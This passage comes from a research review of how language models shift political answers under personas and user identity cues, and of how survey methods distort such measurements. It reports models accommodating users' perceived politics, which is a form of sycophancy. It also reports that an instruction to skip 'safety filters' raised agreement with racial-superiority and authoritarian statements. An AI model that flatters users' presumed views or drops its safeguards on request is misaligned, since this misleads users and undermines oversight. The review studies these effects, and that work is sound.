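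Each model responded under four conditions:

- the news item alone;
- the item and a description of the user as a member of one of Pew's nine typology groups;
- the item and a first-person opinion that gave no clues to the writer's identity;
- the item, the description and an opinion.

A panel of three language models, two of them among the 13 being tested, scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Fu and colleagues measured a model's susceptibility as the gap between its shifts in score for right-wing and left-wing users.

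All 13 models moved toward the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had stated no opinion. The models that responded most to the user's identity tended to respond least to the user's stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76).

| Model | Gap from identity alone | Gap from opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

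The negative number for Kimi-K2.5 means that it argued against the user's stated opinion. A test based only on opinions would make it look resistant to accommodation, although it responded more to identity than the other two models did. When the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, every model shifted less than the sum of its separate shifts. When the two conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. For example, when a user from Pew's Committed Conservatives group expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved nearly seven points to the right.

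A more conservative label didn't always produce a larger shift. Faith and Flag Conservatives are the most right-wing group in Pew's typology, but six of the 13 models moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less for them than for Committed Conservatives. Fu and colleagues read some of these responses and found that they were more detached and commented on the group instead of adopting its perspective. An experiment that tests only the most extreme label could therefore underestimate how far a model moves for conservatives.

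Identity and opinion aren't perfectly separated, because the identity description is a full paragraph that includes typical views, such as a preference for military strength over diplomacy, and so partly tells the model what the user thinks. Identity also appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, while the opinion appeared in the user's message. Fu and colleagues swapped these positions in a small check with 30 items per model, testing identity in one model and opinion in another, and both effects remained significant. They didn't test whether the correlation across all 13 models would hold after the swap. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, since the judges' average scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 on 100 responses from the condition with both signals.

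### "I am" and "You are" compared directly

These experiments all changed what the model knew about the user, but none showed that "I am" and "You are" prompts work differently. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tried both on the same questions. It used 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties, and compared the models' answers (agree, disagree or neutral) with the parties' official ones. In the default run, all six models tested agreed most with left-wing and green parties.

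They then wrote prompts about the leaders of the parliamentary groups. One version began "Hello, I am", making the politician the user, and the other began "You are", asking the model to play the politician. Both gave the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. They expected the model to stay closer to its default position when the politician was the user.

The detailed results are for ChatGPT-3.5. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the model agreed with each politician's own party than it did in the default run.

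| Politician's party | Default agreement | Increase with "I am" | Increase with "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Greens | 63.5% | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| CDU-CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| Average | | 8.9 | 8.6 |

Batzner and colleagues report no notable difference between the two prompts, and the averages support that. They propose calling both effects "personalization" instead of sycophancy. Sycophancy implies an attempt to flatter, and a questionnaire can't reveal a model's intent or how a user would perceive its answers.

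The two prompts had similar effects on average, but their effects differed by politician. "You are" had a larger effect for the conservative leader, while "I am" had a larger effect for the Left and Green leaders. These gaps were 3 to 4.4 points, compared with a typical variation of about one point between repeated runs. If the FDP counts as right of centre, the left-right asymmetry also differed, with the average shift for right-wing politicians being 1.2 times that for left-wing ones under "I am" and 1.8 times under "You are".

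The evidence also covers only one old model and one well-known politician per party. "I am Friedrich Merz" gives a model far more information than "I am a conservative", and few real users lead parliamentary groups. With either version, ChatGPT-3.5's answers under the AfD leader's name still agreed more with the CDU-CSU and the FDP than with the AfD.

Fu and colleagues provide evidence that giving a model a persona and telling it about the user can have separate effects. They gave five of their models a political persona while also varying who the user was, so a model with a left-wing persona might answer a conservative user. The persona had a large influence on where answers fell on the left–right scale, explaining 11% to 25% of the variation in scores, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion moved the answers. Models with a persona still adjusted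 their answers to the user, but from a different starting point. Giving a chatbot a centrist persona may therefore change its default politics without making it less responsive to its users' politics.

A prompt's wording alone doesn't show why a model's answers shift. A shift after "I am a conservative" could come from accommodating the user or from role-play, and *GermanPartiesQA* shows that describing the user and assigning the model a persona can have similar average effects. To claim that one of these prompts measures sycophancy, researchers need to run both on the same model and questions, and preferably combine them so that the persona and the user disagree. Comparing Törnberg and Schimmel's asker cues with persona prompts from other experiments isn't enough, because the studies also differ in their models, questions, labels and baselines.

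## Persona answers compared with those of real partisans

Only real conservatives' answers to the same questions can show whether a conservative persona matches, understates or exaggerates their views. The size of a persona's shift doesn't show whether it is accurate, because even a perfectly accurate model may have to shift much further in one direction than in the other.

### Early simulations of American voters

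Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) started much of this work with *Out of One, Many*. They described American survey respondents to GPT-3 by traits such as race, gender, age, income, party and ideology, and had it answer in their place. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, credit them with introducing this "silicon sampling" and note that GPT-3's answers correlated with human votes. However, party alone predicts most votes, so they are easy to match.

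In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues steered models to answer Pew's opinion questions as members of particular demographic groups would. The models' answers still differed from the groups' actual answers.

For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues built personas from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had them rate political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) report in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* that the overall averages resembled human ones, but subgroups of personas were more partisan than the same subgroups of people. Later researchers also cite Bisbee and colleagues for finding that simulated samples vary too little.

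### Wrong averages, too little variation and wrong relations

A simulated group can fail in three ways, and a measure that detects one failure can miss another. Suppose 100 real conservatives answer two questions, on taxes and climate policy, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most conservative. On each question, half answer 4 and half answer 6, and a person's answer on taxes does not predict their answer on climate. The table compares the real group with three simulated groups of 100.

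| Group | Answers (taxes, climate) | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation | Wasserstein distance per question, divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conservatives | 25 each of (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4), (6, 6) | 5 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Wrong mean | 25 each of (5, 5), (5, 7), (7, 5), (7, 7) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Too little variation | 100 of (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | undefined | 0.17 |
| Wrong relations | 50 each of (4, 4), (6, 6) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

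The first simulated group is too conservative. The second has the right average, but its members all give the same answer. Both are the same Wasserstein distance from the real group, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that a persona is too extreme. The third group matches the real one on each question separately. But half of its members answer 6 on both questions, compared with a quarter of the real conservatives, so a researcher who used it to count consistent conservatives would get twice the true number.

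All three failures occur in current models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to US surveys. The table compares the simulated answers with the human ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and ranges cover three surveys.

| Ratio to the human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol (one survey) |
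|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 |

The personas were too partisan, too alike within each party and too consistent across issues such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Political scientists have long found that most people form opinions issue by issue and that consistent ideologies are concentrated among those who follow politics closely, but the simulated public consisted largely of ideologues. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest errors, but it gave all of a persona's answers in a single reply, which may have made them more consistent. The comparison doesn't show whether the Democratic or the Republican personas were less accurate.

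### Where models place the parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, studied whether models, like people, exaggerate party differences through the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a group by whatever sets it apart from others. For example, only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but people overestimate the share because red hair is rarer in other groups.

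The researchers took ten ANES questions on topics such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion. Survey respondents had placed themselves on each scale and said where they thought each party stood. Six models then placed the parties, 20 times each. The table gives averages, calculated from the published scores, for the nine questions with seven-point scales, where 7 is the Republican end.

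| Source of the placement | Democrats | Republicans | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters placing themselves | 3.40 | 4.53 | 1.13 |
| People placing the parties | 3.13 | 4.65 | 1.52 |
| Llama 2 70B placing the parties | 2.78 | 4.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-3.5 placing the parties | 2.38 | 6.07 | 3.70 |

People overstated the distance between the parties' voters by about a third, while GPT-3.5 more than tripled it. The models differed in which party they exaggerated more, so these results don't support a general tendency to exaggerate conservatives more than progressives. GPT-3.5 exaggerated the Republicans more, placing them 1.5 points too far right and the Democrats 1.0 too far left. Llama 2 exaggerated the Democrats more, as people did, by 0.6 points against 0.4 for the Republicans. In a separate check on all ten questions, GPT-4 also exaggerated the Democrats more, placing them about 1.5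 points too far left and the Republicans about 0.5 too far right.

The comparison with voters is not entirely fair, because a model asked about the Republican Party might reasonably describe its platform or its politicians rather than its average voter. The people who placed the parties answered the same question as the models, so they are the better reference. GPT-3.5 still placed the parties further toward the extremes than these people did, by 1.4 points for the Republicans and 0.8 for the Democrats.

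Another problem is that the ANES file pools surveys from 1948 to 2020, while the prompts asked where the parties stand without naming a year. A model that correctly describes today's parties could therefore look wrong on questions where opinion has changed a great deal over those decades, such as whether women should have an equal role in business and government or belong in the home.

Old data can also make one persona look less accurate than the other. Suppose Republicans averaged 4.5 on a question in an old survey and average 5.0 today, while Democrats haven't changed. A model that portrays both of today's parties perfectly would appear half a point too conservative on Republicans and exactly right on Democrats. This could happen when current models are tested on Santurkar and colleagues' questions, because the human answers date from 2017 to 2021. Researchers can reduce the risk by using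 a recent survey or telling the model which year to answer for.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three prompts that might reduce the exaggeration. One warned the model about the heuristic, another gave the same warning along with the model's first answer and asked for a revision, and a third asked for reasons. To score the results, they took the answer that most distinguished one party from the other in the model's responses. They calculated how many times likelier the model was to give that answer for that party than for the other, then divided this ratio by the share of the party's real voters who chose the answer. A high score means that the model strongly associates the party with an answer that few of its real voters give.

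On the ANES questions, the three prompts lowered GPT-4's index from 115 to between 25 and 33, close to the value of 18 for real voters. They also lowered the index for GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2. Asking for reasons gave the lowest average across the six models, though revision lowered the index most for GPT-4 and Gemini. Two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, started at about 11 and had little room to improve, and the warning raised Llama 3's index to 17. The index also falls when a model answers less consistently, so a lower value doesn't prove that the placements moved closer to the voters' averages.

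### Whether models caricature conservatives more

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, looked for caricature in free text. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, including a liberal and a conservative, with 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. A text counted as caricature if a classifier could distinguish it from what an unspecified person would write on the topic, and if its wording also leaned toward what the persona writes when given no topic. For example, a conservative persona that responds to a question about computers by talking about conservatism would meet both conditions.

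"Conservative", but not "liberal", was among the five most exaggerated personas in both formats. Exaggeration varied greatly by topic. It was worst on broad, uncontroversial subjects such as health, relationships and finance, and milder on specific or controversial ones. The gap between uncontroversial and controversial topics was widest for the two political personas, so GPT-4 caricatured them most on the subjects least related to politics. The interview questions came from Pew's surveys, and the answers were about as exaggerated as forum posts on specific topics. Political questionnaires may therefore produce less caricature than everyday conversation. The method compares GPT-4's texts only with other texts by GPT-4, not with human answers.

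Michailidis and colleagues removed statements from personas to find which ones cause the exaggeration. They based each persona on a respondent to the 2020 ANES, stating the person's demographics, ideology, main concerns, party and vote, along with the groups and politicians the person "loves" (rated 90 or more out of 100) or "hates" (10 or less). In the main results, which are for GPT-4o mini, the full description produced a gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other that was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing the "love" and "hate" statements reduced the gap to the human level, and removing party and vote as well reduced it below that level.

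Other answers depended on different parts of the persona description. Personas with the full description almost uniformly attributed honesty, intelligence and generosity to their own party, and hypocrisy, selfishness and meanness to the other. Removing the "love" and "hate" statements barely changed this, and the gap between the parties' ratings shrank only after the researchers removed party identification. No version of the persona was accurate on every measure, so a persona tuned to match one survey result may not match another.

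When asked whom they would follow on social media, the full Democratic and Republican personas were about equally partisan. A difference appeared only when statements were removed from the personas. With all three kinds removed, 46.0% of Democratic personas would follow a member of the other party, compared with 22.4% of Republican ones. Michailidis and colleagues connect this difference with evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more. But the Republican personas were closer to their own human benchmark, Twitter data from the 2012 election, in which 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. The benchmark is weak because it is old and covers only people who followed politicians.

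They cite *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) for the claim about right-leaning users. Nudo and colleagues had six models reply to posts on X as 1,186 real users, based on either the user's political leaning alone or the user's biography and 30 earlier posts. They conclude that the models caricatured both left- and right-leaning users, but right-leaning users more.

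The figures in the article give this conclusion only limited support. Politically charged hashtags were slightly more overused in Republican replies than in Democratic ones. But the most overused symbol reported was the rainbow emoji, a progressive marker, which DeepSeek used nearly 20 times as often as people did. When given only a user's leaning, most models made Republicans less consistently partisan than the real users were. DeepSeek's Republican replies were recognisably pro-Republican about 45% of the time when it had only the user's leaning, and 95% of the time when it had the user's posts. The replies were also written for an audience, which may exaggerate partisanship in a way that survey answers do not.

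### Life stories and issue-by-issue deviations

Direct comparisons of survey answers are better evidence that one persona matches real partisans less accurately than the other. On moral questionnaires, the conservative persona usually had the larger error. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on questions about the parties in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, which tested whether replacing short persona descriptions with long life stories would make the answers more accurate.

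The researchers had models answer open-ended interview questions as an invented person, which produced transcripts averaging about 2,500 tokens. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text. From about 40,000 transcripts, the researchers picked those that matched the demographics of real survey respondents. They used base models, which have had pre-training but no instruction tuning or human feedback, because chat models tend to write in a uniform voice.

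They compared the personas with people on three surveys. One asked partisans to rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Another asked whether each party would undermine democracy to win, and a third asked how partisans think the other side sees them. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the personas' answers and the human answers, averaged over the five base models. The short prompt, one of Santurkar and colleagues' methods, describes the persona in the second person, as in "You are a Republican".

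| Survey | Democrats, short prompt | Democrats, life story | Republicans, short prompt | Republicans, life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the parties | 0.141 | 0.090 | 0.176 | 0.137 |
| Undermining democracy | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.182 | 0.139 |
| How the other side sees us | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.140 |

Life stories brought both personas' answers closer to those of real partisans on all three surveys. The distance fell by 31% to 39% for the Democratic personas and by 22% to 29% for the Republican ones, which started out less accurate and ended up further behind in relative terms. One component of the method, rejecting inconsistent stories, helped the Republican personas more. In a test with a single model, it reduced their distance by 54%, compared with 41% for the Democratic personas.

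Here the personas understated the partisan gap. Real partisans rated their own party about 1.6 points better than its opponents rated it, while the gap was 0.7 to 1.3 points with life-story personas and smaller still with short prompts. An inaccurate portrayal of Republicans can therefore be too mild rather than exaggerated.

Kang and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method with GPT-4o, a chat model. Its gaps in the party ratings were slightly smaller than the human ones (1.26 and 1.49). But Cohen's d, which rises as the spread of answers shrinks, was 3.6 for Democrats and 3.8 for Republicans, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 in people. It greatly overstated the difference because the simulated partisans agreed with one another too much.

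The issue-deviation personas described earlier address how answers relate to one another. Each simulated respondent is assigned random but lasting departures from the party line, with more for those who rarely follow politics. The researchers then sharpen the model's probabilities so that each persona answers more consistently, and adjust the totals to match real polls.

With Qwen3.8-27B on one survey, the correlation between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human value, a difference about as large as sampling error alone would produce. Simpler fixes, such as raising the randomness setting or telling the model that people hold mixed views, also lowered the correlation, but mainly by making answers erratic. Personas given these simpler fixes switched sides 15% to 18% of the time when asked the same question twice, compared with 7.4% for the issue-deviation personas and 8.1% for real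 respondents over ten days.

This repair can't show whether a model can accurately reproduce conservatives' views. In the main tests, the researchers adjusted the answers separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans, so the adjustment itself made each party's averages correct. They also don't report accuracy by party. With this party-by-party adjustment, the method did worse than asking for mixed views on GPT-6.1 Sol, whose probabilities they couldn't sharpen.

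### Changing their minds after deliberation

A persona that gives accurate answers to a survey might still respond unrealistically to new information. Wali and Tayyab tested this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters received balanced briefings on five policy areas and deliberated about them. The voters answered the same questions before and after. The researchers built a persona for each voter from 13 attributes, gave it the same briefings and compared the changes in the personas' and voters' answers to 72 questions.

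The clearest differences were on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether those supporters think clearly. People became 0.21 points less hostile on scales from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much. DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, and GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Wali and Tayyab call this pattern "self-sycophancy", meaning that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of weighing the information.

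Part of the effect may come from giving the models a long text, whatever its subject. When the researchers replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the shift that deliberation produced in people. Gemini's shift of 1.36 points after the real briefings therefore can't all be a response to their arguments. The comparison is also imperfect because people discussed the issues with one another, while the models in the main test only received text. Results were similar in a further test that gave the models other personas' responses.

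The results for GPT-5.1 by party show how personas can shift almost equally and still differ in accuracy:

| Group | Change in real people | Change in GPT-5.1's personas | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.07 | +0.37 | 0.44 |
| Republicans | −0.37 | +0.41 | 0.78 |
| Independents | −0.26 | +0.69 | 0.95 |

The Democratic and Republican personas became more hostile by nearly the same amount, which Wali and Tayyab take as evidence against a one-sided training bias. The error was still almost twice as large for the Republican persona as for the Democratic one, because real Republicans had softened much more than real Democrats.

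## How labels, questions and answer formats affect the result

The asymmetry is C + P − 2N, so a measurement error that shifts the default score and both persona scores equally cancels out. An error in one persona's score changes the asymmetry by the same amount, while an error in the default score changes it by twice as much in the opposite direction. The most important errors are therefore those that affect the default and persona runs differently.

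### Labels

The size of the asymmetry depends on how extreme the persona labels are. A more extreme conservative label raises C and enlarges the asymmetry, while a more extreme progressive label lowers P and shrinks it. "Progressive" is a fairly narrow term and "conservative" is a broad one, so pairing them should make the asymmetry look smaller than it is, if it has any effect.

The label "Democrat" has the opposite problem. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), most models' policy answers were closest to those of voters who call themselves strong Democrats. Such a model would have to move right to portray an average Democrat accurately. P would then be higher than N, and the asymmetry would grow even though the portrayal was correct.

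Researchers can use people's self-placement to calibrate a pair of labels. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* uses a seven-point scale from 1 ("extremely liberal") to 7 ("extremely conservative"), with 4 for moderates. A researcher can ask people which labels they accept and where they place themselves on this scale, then choose two labels whose users are equally far from 4. The researcher can then ask each persona to place itself on the same scale. The numbers below are invented.

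| Label | Average self-placement of people who accept it | Distance from 4 | Persona's self-placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Liberal | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conservative | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Here "liberal" is the right label to pair with "conservative". The last column shows a separate problem, that the model treats "conservative" as a full point more extreme than real conservatives do. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) includes a similar check, in which personas described by their values placed themselves on a left–right scale from 1 to 10 and the researchers compared the results with those of Spanish survey respondents.

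The calibration has to use labels that people choose for themselves. Pew defined and named the Progressive Left, and 79% of the group's members call their views liberal, including 42% who call them very liberal, according to Pew's description in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). The method also works poorly for "right-authoritarian", because few people would call themselves authoritarian.

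Two labels can match on self-placement but still differ on policy. In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), Americans' self-placements formed a nearly symmetric pattern across the parties, but their average agreement with policies was more tightly clustered and slightly left of centre. A careful study would therefore also compare how people who use each label answer policy questions.

Few experiments have varied the strength of the labels. Bućan and colleagues wrote each persona at three strengths, from hedged and moderate to uncompromising, and checked whether the seven models changed their answers on the same questions as one another. The average correlation between models was 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate personas, depending on the direction of the persona, and 0.66 to 0.81 for the most extreme ones. Responses to mild labels apparently vary more from model to model, so researchers should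 calibrate these labels separately for each model.

Debevc and colleagues compared short labels with descriptions several sentences long. The longer descriptions pushed the larger models further toward the ends of the economic axis but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. They also tested a "centrist" persona, which was a poor substitute for a neutral baseline. With this persona, Gemma 3 27B's share of strong answers ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") fell from about 60% to about 25%, but its answers leaned left-libertarian nearly as consistently as before.

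### Acquiescence and the direction of the statements

Törnberg and Schimmel coded each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test by hand. Agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of them and the left-wing answer to 20, and the other six aren't political. Nearly all of the imbalance is on the social axis, where the split is 25 to 10, compared with 11 to 10 on the economic axis.

A respondent who answers "agree" to every statement gets +1 on each of the 36 right-coded statements and −1 on each of the 20 left-coded ones. The total is +16, and dividing by 62 gives an average of +0.26 on a scale from −2 to +2. Answering "strongly agree" throughout doubles the average to +0.52.

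Partial acquiescence has a smaller effect. Suppose a model's real answers average −1.1 but it gives an automatic "agree" 10% of the time, roughly the size of the effect in human surveys. Its score is then 0.9 × (−1.1) + 0.1 × 0.26 = −0.96. Only 0.03 of the 0.14-point change comes from the imbalance. The rest comes from automatic answers replacing left-wing ones.

If the default run and both personas acquiesce equally, the imbalance cancels out of the asymmetry, but the asymmetry still shrinks by 10% because acquiescence dilutes the real answers. If only the default run acquiesces, the asymmetry falls by about 0.27. Acquiescence can therefore hide a larger conservative shift, as may have happened in the moral-questionnaire experiment by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues.

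The imbalance matters more under the test's official scoring, which Debevc and colleagues reconstructed by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. They calculate that a model that always picks "strongly disagree" would score 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, which runs from −10 to 10. They call this social score authoritarian, but most of the social statements are worded in an authoritarian direction, so rejecting them should produce a libertarian score. The 4.36-point distance does fit the weights they recovered.

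Reversed statements solve the problem. For example, a researcher can pair "The rich are too highly taxed" with "The rich are not taxed enough". If r is the agreement score for the right-wing version and l the score for the left-wing version, then:

political position = (r − l) / 2

acquiescence = (r + l) / 2

A model that agrees with both versions (+1 and +1) gets a position of 0 and an acquiescence of 1. A model that disagrees with the first and agrees with the second gets a position of −1 and an acquiescence of 0. The two versions should use equally neutral vocabulary, because loaded terms can shift answers by themselves. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" without changing the underlying question. The swap changed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

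If the questionnaire cannot be changed, a researcher can average the right-coded and left-coded statements separately and then take the mean of the two averages. Debevc and colleagues did this for the social axis. Otherwise, a model that gave every social statement the same answer could have appeared to follow a persona on 72% of them.

Whether language models acquiesce depends on the model and the format. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports their finding that the models generally didn't reproduce human response biases, including acquiescence and sensitivity to the order of options. Models trained with human feedback were less sensitive to wording changes that bias people but more sensitive to changes that don't.

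Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, thought the acquiescence part of that test was too small, at 176 questions, and ambiguously phrased. It relied on forms such as "wouldn't you say", where the meaning of "yes" isn't always clear. Braun gave five models 37,975 question variations based on legal texts. In English, replacing a choice between two named answers with a yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. When Braun asked whether the models disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still gave more "no" answers. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

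*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A model that favours "no" would score slightly to the left on the Political Compass Test. The yes/no results come from logic and legal tasks, so they may not carry over to political statements. They are still a good reason to measure acquiescence in every model and condition instead of assuming the human pattern.

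### Offensive and factual statements

A model may refuse to respond to some Political Compass statements because they are offensive. Two examples are that the respondent's race has many superior qualities and that people with serious inheritable disabilities shouldn't be allowed to reproduce. Agreement is the right-wing answer to both, so refusals on them affect only right-wing statements.

How researchers handle refusals affects the asymmetry. Suppose a model playing a conservative would have rejected both statements, as many real conservatives would, but refuses to answer. Leaving out the refusals raises C, because the two rejections would have counted as left-wing answers. Recording the refusals as neutral also raises C, but by less. If the default run refuses instead, either method raises N and shrinks the asymmetry.

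Bućan and colleagues found that their software had been recording unusable answers as neutral without warning. They changed it to treat these answers as missing, log the reason for each failure and repeat the request once with an identical prompt. The correction changed their main averages by at most 0.124 points on a 100-point scale. They also gave DeepSeek explicit permission to refuse, and it refused only 5 of 420 questions under extreme personas, so the forced format wasn't preventing many refusals, at least for that model.

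Törnberg and Schimmel left out the 5.5% of answers in their main experiment that they couldn't read. If these answers were spread evenly over the six conditions, leaving them out could have changed the share of answers closer to Democrats by at most about 5.5 percentage points, much less than the conservative cue did. But if they were all in one condition, a third of its answers would be missing. Researchers should therefore report how many answers they couldn't read in each condition.

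Pressing a model to answer can be worse than accepting a refusal. Debevc and colleagues tested an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, the instruction raised their agreement with the claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. Agreement also rose by 1.22 steps for a statement praising one-party states and by 1.20 for one endorsing astrology. The astrology result suggests that the models became more willing to agree with whatever they read. Because most of the social statements are authoritarian, all 12 model variants scored more authoritarian, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. A researcher who adds such an instruction only to the persona runs could mistake its effect for a conservative shift.

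Factual statements can also make a model's default score more left-wing for a reason that isn't political. Törnberg and Schimmel count it as left-wing to agree that society should heed the warnings of climate science, and a model trained to be accurate will probably agree. If the model strongly agrees by default and as a progressive but strongly disagrees as a conservative, the statement adds 4/62, or about 0.06 points, to the asymmetry, but it adds nothing if the model agrees in all three conditions.

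Marking factual statements in advance and reporting the asymmetry with and without them is better than removing them, because real progressives and conservatives answer some of them differently. If the asymmetry were much smaller without these statements, that would mean much of the conservative shift came from the model giving inaccurate answers to fit the persona.

### Forced choice and open answers

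*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) found, according to Bernardelle and colleagues, that the same model can answer differently when researchers replace multiple choice with open-ended questions, change the prompt template or reframe the task. Wright and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test to several models in both formats. Bernardelle and colleagues report that demographic details in a persona significantly changed the models' positions, and that closed and open questions could produce different results.

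Forced choice probably enlarges the asymmetry when the model would otherwise hedge often in the default run. Suppose a model's default score is −0.3 in open answers, mildly left, but −1.1 when it has to pick a side. If the persona scores are the same in both formats, forced choice adds 1.6 points to the asymmetry. Personas seem to hedge less than the default run. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, neutral answers nearly disappeared under the radical left persona.

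Later evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study that found stronger cultural effects without forced choice and another that found fairly consistent results across the two formats. Debevc and colleagues had models write a free answer before choosing an option. The models' default positions moved about 0.7 points left on economics and 0.7 points toward the libertarian end, the opposite of what hedging would produce. But only 12 prompt versions per model matched across the two formats, and the uncertainty ranges included zero.

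They also compared the Qwen 3 models with and without explicit reasoning. Averaged over the default run and all the personas, economic scores were 0.33 points further left with reasoning. The area over which scores scattered when the prompt varied was also roughly half as large. The runs with reasoning used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not have caused these differences. Still, running the default with reasoning and the personas without it could by itself create an asymmetry.

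*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* challenges questionnaires more strongly. It compares eight models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to ready-made replies to everyday requests. The 104 requests came from chatbot conversations and advice forums, and each had five possible replies. The researchers could link replies to values because 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and had also answered a value questionnaire.

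For seven of the models, similarity scores compare the changes under left-wing and right-wing personas with the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The scores run from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

| Persona | Questionnaire answers | Replies to everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | +0.86 | +0.65 |
| Right-wing | +0.70 | −0.69 |

On the questionnaire, both personas shifted the models' values in roughly the expected direction. In everyday replies, the right-wing persona shifted them in nearly the opposite direction to real right-wing Europeans. Female and male personas showed a similar split (+0.62 and −0.59), and the average over all eight personas was close to zero. These results suggest that every persona prompt may have changed the replies in much the same way, which would make one member of each opposing pair appear to match people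 and the other appear to contradict them. This explanation is simpler than a failure specific to right-wing personas, though that is also possible.

The researchers used a fixed set of replies, so the results might differ for text the models write themselves. Even so, a large and realistic shift in questionnaire answers isn't good evidence that the persona will affect ordinary conversation in the same way.

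### Option order

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2023) found that the layout of the options can produce much of what looks like opinion in models' survey answers. According to *GYROval*, once they adjusted for the order and labelling of the options, models' choices tended toward "uniformly random survey responses".

A tendency to choose the first option looks exactly like acquiescence when the list starts with "strongly agree", and like the reverse when it starts with "strongly disagree". An order effect therefore changes the asymmetry in the same way as acquiescence does. It is most likely to matter when no answer is clearly more probable than the others, because a weak preference for one position in the list can then decide the answer.

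Debevc and colleagues controlled for this by using four layouts, in which they reversed the order of the answers, the letters or numbers attached to them, both, or neither. A model that always picks the first position or the letter A averages zero across the four. Layout had a statistically significant effect on both axes in all the models above 1 billion parameters, but the personas still produced clearly different positions, especially in the largest models. A researcher can get most of the benefit with two layouts by asking every question with the scale in both directions and averaging the scores.

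### Repeated answers, temperature and significance

A single run of a questionnaire can be very noisy. Based on the weights that Debevc and colleagues recovered, the scores of a model answering the Political Compass Test at random would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. The economic score is noisier because it depends on only 18 statements. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the standard deviations to 0.2 and 0.12.

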